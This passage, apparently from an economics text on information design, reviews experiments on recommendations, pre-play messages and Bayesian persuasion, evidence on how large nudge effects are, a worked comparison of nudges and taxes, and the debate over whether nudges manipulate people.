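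| The same, but both yield a third of the time | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| One dares, but both dare a fifth of the time | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Both yield four times in five, otherwise one dares | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

The first three schemes satisfy the obedience constraints. The fourth doesn't, because a player who hears "yield" and expects the other to obey would get 8 on average by daring and only about 6.6 by yielding. The fourth scheme was a check on whether people simply do what an experimenter suggests, and they didn't. By the last five rounds, they followed only 51% of its recommendations, compared with 76% of the second scheme's.

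The third scheme is as valid in theory as the first two, but players barely followed it, probably because obeying is worthwhile only if others obey too. If the other player obeys, a player told to "dare" can expect them to yield two times in three, which is just enough to make daring worthwhile. Given how often people actually obeyed, the other player yielded a little under 60% of the time, so daring and yielding were worth almost the same. Duffy and Feltovich found that players who obeyed more often earned more under the first two schemes, but found no significant relationship between following a "dare" recommendation and earning more under the third.

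Even the successful schemes raised payoffs very little. Players averaged 5.39 without recommendations, and none of the differences in average payoff between the four schemes was statistically significant. The simple traffic light, which in theory should give the second-highest payoffs, did slightly better than the scheme that should give the highest.

*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007) had already examined why people disobey recommendations. It used a version of Chicken in which following the recommendations would give each player about 31 points, compared with 20 in the mixed equilibrium. According to Duffy and Feltovich, players followed about 80% of the recommendations, so they earned well above the mixed equilibrium payoff but less than if everyone had always obeyed.

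One possible explanation is that people dislike a scheme that sometimes tells them to yield while the other player dares. To test this, Cason and Sharma replaced the opponents with robots that always obeyed, and people then followed the scheme. They still followed it when another person received the robot's earnings, so resentment of a luckier opponent can't have been the main problem. People had lacked confidence that the other player would obey, which is part of the theory's assumption that agents play the designer's preferred equilibrium.

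### Messages before a coordination game

Aumann objected that a promise to take the risk in his coordination game carries no information, because players want the other to take it whatever they plan to do themselves. But Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, reports data showing that promises work if the sender writes before choosing.

In the experiment, 162 participants at a university in Barcelona played ten rounds in changing, anonymous pairs. The sender marked their intended action on a slip of paper, which the other player saw before choosing.

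| | Pairs in which both took the risk |
|---|---|
| No message | 19% |
| Sender promised the risky action, then chose | 90% |
| Sender chose, then promised the risky action | 46% |

The last figure varied so much from group to group that Charness couldn't distinguish the results statistically from those with no message.

When the sender wrote first, receivers took the risk after 94% of promises, and senders kept 94% of their promises. Receivers were right to trust the promises, but in the riskiest of the three versions the margin was small. Taking the risk in that version is worthwhile only if the other player does so at least 87.5% of the time, and senders kept their word in 79 of 89 cases, or just under 89%.

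The same slips of paper had almost no effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate in 80% of cases, but senders and receivers defected in 90% of all choices. This fits the theory that a signal can't make a dominated action worth taking. It also suggests that feeling bound by what they had written wasn't the only reason people kept their promises in the coordination game.

Other experiments found messages less effective. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) used a game in which the safe action paid 800 whatever the other player did, so a player who planned to take it gained nothing by misleading the other. According to Charness, both players took the risky action in 0% of cases without messages, 53% when one player could send a message and 90% when both could. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had both players send messages in a game with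 Aumann's incentive to mislead. Players announced the risky action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Even when both had announced it, players took it only half the time, compared with 96% in a repeat of Cooper and colleagues' game.

So an incentive to mislead can do a lot of damage. Why it did so little in Barcelona is less clear, since Clark and colleagues' game requires the same seven-in-eight confidence as Charness's riskiest version. One difference is that only one player spoke in Barcelona, so there was a single promise to believe or doubt.

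Whether one or both players should send messages also depends on what they disagree about. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same action, but each prefers a different one. If both announce their favourite, they are no closer to agreeing. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues found that messages from one player worked best. When both players sent messages, three rounds worked better than one.

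### Persuasion with and without commitment

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019; published in *Econometrica* in 2022) reports a laboratory version of the courtroom example with 384 New York University students. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. A sender who can commit does best by saying "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. A rational receiver then guesses red two times in three.

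Before the draw, the sender publicly chose a rule for sending messages. The message came from that rule with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. Otherwise, the sender chose the message privately after seeing the ball. The probability that the public rule applied works like the institution's credibility in Lipnowski and colleagues' model. Senders could lie in half of the groups, while in the rest they could only tell the truth or withhold it.

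The theory predicts that commitment makes communication more informative when the sender can lie and less informative when the sender can't. Without commitment, the receiver ignores a sender who can lie. A sender who can't lie has to reveal everything without commitment, because the receiver takes silence as a sign that the ball is blue. Commitment lets this sender stay silent about red balls and some blue ones, so silence no longer reveals the colour.

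Both predictions were right about the direction. Fréchette and colleagues scored each rule by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a receiver who used Bayes' rule would make. A score of 0 means that the rule reveals nothing useful and 1 that it reveals everything. When the public rule applied 80% of the time, the scores were:

| | Public rule | Private choice after seeing the ball |
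|---|---|---|
| Senders could lie | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Senders could only withhold | 0.83 | 0.99 |

By the same measure, the theoretically best public rules would score about 0.60 and 0.71. Senders therefore revealed too little when they could lie and too much when they couldn't. The gap remained under full commitment, where in theory banning lies doesn't change how much the receiver learns.

Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to "commitment blindness". Some senders acted as if they had no commitment even when they did, so they lied freely if they could and revealed everything if they couldn't. An aversion to lying can't explain the results, because it would make senders who could lie reveal more than predicted, and they revealed less. If senders outside the laboratory behave similarly, a rule against false statements protects receivers more than the standard theory implies.

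Receivers paid more attention to the public rule when it was more likely to apply. Many didn't follow Bayes' rule, but their behaviour was systematic, and better evidence moved them further. This suggests that more information will help, but designers have less reason to rely on the prosecutor's approach of leaving the receiver exactly indifferent.

Senders may also misjudge what persuades people, which the prosecutor in the theory does not. In two laboratory experiments, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, had senders record true and false video messages about news events. The senders mistakenly expected people to find their true messages more believable than their false ones. When lying would earn them more, most senders whose task was to persuade still told the truth, while most senders without that task lied.

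### Paying or persuading in the laboratory

Few experiments let the same kind of designer try both instruments on the same problem. *Incentives or Persuasion?* (Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, 2019) does so with a persuasion task and a payment task that are parallel in theory. Designers were more successful when they persuaded than when they paid. Agents seemed more demanding when offered money.

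In theory, signals and payments both leave the agent indifferent between obeying and refusing, and the agent obeys. Perhaps people reject a barely sufficient payment because it seems stingy, but don't see barely sufficient evidence as an offer at all. If so, calculations that set the bonus just high enough to cover what the agent gives up underestimate the cost of paying people. But the experiment was deliberately simple. As Fréchette and colleagues point out, it built parts of the equilibrium into the participants' tasks, so it is better evidence of how people respond to good persuasion than of whether they can design it.

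### Informing people and arranging their choices

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence concerns nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term in 2008 for changes to how a choice is presented that forbid nothing and leave its financial consequences much the same. Not all nudges are signals. A letter about an unclaimed tax credit is a signal, and the theory of rational updating covers it, because the letter works by informing people who didn't know about the credit. Automatic enrolment in a pension is different because habit or inattention can make it work even on people who already know the terms.

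The distinction matters for prediction, because beliefs that follow Bayes' rule must average to the prior. If someone already estimates a pension's value correctly, more facts won't change that estimate on average, however well the designer chooses them, whereas a default isn't limited in this way. Many real interventions both inform people and influence them in other ways. A household whose energy bill compares it with its neighbours learns something about its consumption and may also feel embarrassed.

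### How large are the effects?

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudge trials in academic journals with every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government. The units' 126 randomised trials involved 23 million people and included the failures, which avoided the usual problem that researchers publish mainly their successes.

| | Average effect | Relative to the control group |
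|---|---|---|
| 26 trials from academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% higher |
| 126 trials by nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% higher |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Suppose 26% of people normally sign up for something, and a researcher randomly assigns 250 people to a nudge and 250 to a control group. The sign-up rates would have to differ by nearly 8 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, a trial this small would find a difference that large only by luck, and if journals print only significant results, the published effect will be more than five times too large. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the behaviors targeted and the methods used.

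A broader review, *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022), led to a similar dispute. It combined more than 400 estimates from over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations of the outcome. In a yes-or-no choice where half of people would say yes anyway, an effect of this size raises that share by about 21 percentage points. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as its default, had larger effects than providing information or helping people follow through on their intentions.

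Mertens and colleagues had reported signs of publication bias. Maier and colleagues (2022) adjusted for it in their reply, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, by averaging over several statistical models of how results get selected for publication. The estimated average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. They also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work even if the average is close to zero. In another reply, Szaszi and colleagues argued that with so much variation, nobody should expect large and consistent effects. Mertens and colleagues responded that research should now focus on when and why particular nudges work.

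Maier and colleagues' estimate is about the same size as the nudge units', although the title of their reply sounds incompatible with the units' small but clear success. The nudge units' figures imply that roughly 17.5% of people in their control groups did what the government wanted. At that rate, the units' effect of 1.4 percentage points is about 0.04 standard deviations. The main difference is precision. The nudge units' samples were large enough to distinguish such a small effect from zero, which a correction applied to a biased literature cannot do. A designer who plans to send letters or reminders should therefore expect to change the behaviour of one or two people in a hundred, which may still justify the cost, though changing a default could do more.

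### Nudges against taxes

An intervention can change behaviour without making anyone better off, so economists who compare nudges with taxes have to measure welfare. They usually judge a person's welfare by what that person would choose if well informed and attentive, then subtract any harm to others.

Suppose two smokers each buy one more pack a week for every dollar by which they overvalue a pack. The first values cigarettes correctly, but the second underestimates the damage to his health and overvalues each pack by $4, so he buys four packs too many. Someone who buys e packs too many or too few in a week loses e²/2 dollars, because the loss per pack rises steadily from almost nothing on the first mistaken pack to e dollars on the last. Without any policy, the two smokers' total loss is $8 a week.

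- A tax of $2 per pack makes the first smoker buy two too few and leaves the second buying two too many. The total loss is 2 + 2 = 4, if the government returns the revenue.
- A label that corrects the second smoker's mistake, and tells the first nothing new, reduces the loss to 0.

Now suppose each pack also does h dollars of harm to other people. With the label alone, both smokers ignore that harm and each buys h packs too many, for a total loss of h². A tax of 2 + h covers the harm but still charges both smokers the same amount, so the loss stays at 4. The label is therefore better if h is below 2, which is the standard deviation of the smokers' mistakes (0 and 4).

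*Judging Nudging* (List and colleagues, 2023) derives a condition of this kind. Nudges beat taxes if the spread of people's mistakes, weighted by how strongly they respond to price, exceeds the average harm to others. List and colleagues applied the condition using more than 300 published estimates of how people respond to nudges and prices. Nudges did better for cigarettes, where mistakes vary a lot, and taxes did better for household energy, where harm to others matters more. For flu vaccination, subsidies probably did better than nudges. In the example, a label combined with a tax of h would remove the whole loss, but List and colleagues found that using both doesn't always improve much on the better of the two.

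The label in the example is unrealistically precise because it affects only the person who is wrong. Suppose instead that an alarming label lowers the first smoker's valuation by $3 and the second's by $1. Total purchases still fall by four packs, as they did with the ideal label. But the first smoker now buys three packs too few and the second three too many, so the loss is 4.5 + 4.5 = 9, worse than doing nothing.

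*When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott et al., 2022) argues that a nudge's average effect on behaviour is a poor guide to its value, because its value also depends on whether it reduces the differences between people's mistakes. If taxes are already set at the best level, the average effect doesn't matter at all, since a tax could have produced it. In randomised experiments, fuel-economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks changed choices in the intended direction. In the paper's model, both labels may still have lowered welfare by making mistakes more unequal.

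Both papers' results depend on estimates of how wrong people are, which are harder to obtain than estimates of what they buy. Signals can also be hard to distinguish from payoff changes. If a warning label works by making a drink less enjoyable, it changes the payoff, much like a tax that raises no revenue.

### Is it manipulation?

Some philosophers object that arranging choices to exploit inattention is a form of manipulation. Hausman and Welch (2010) contrast it with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and lets them judge for themselves. With a payment, people at least know what they are being offered. Luc Bovens (2009) argues that many nudges work best "in the dark", when people don't notice them.

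Thaler and Sunstein answer that somebody has to arrange the choice. A pension form, for example, needs a rule that either enrols employees who don't return it or leaves them out. They also require that opting out be easy and that the designer be willing to defend the arrangement in public. The need for some rule is a good answer to the complaint that defaults exist at all. Because it doesn't justify any particular default, it is a weaker defence of a designer who picks the one that benefits her.

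Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) tested the claim about secrecy in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*. They told people filling in instructions for their end-of-life care that the form had a default meant to influence them, and the default still affected their choices. So a designer may be able to disclose a default without losing its effect, which answers Bovens's worry about secrecy. It doesn't fully answer Hausman and Welch's worry, because people may know about a default and still follow it out of inertia.

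Using only true information to influence people doesn't necessarily help them. The prosecutor deceives nobody, yet his investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. A default that enrols forgetful employees in a pension they want does help them, even though it bypasses their reasoning.
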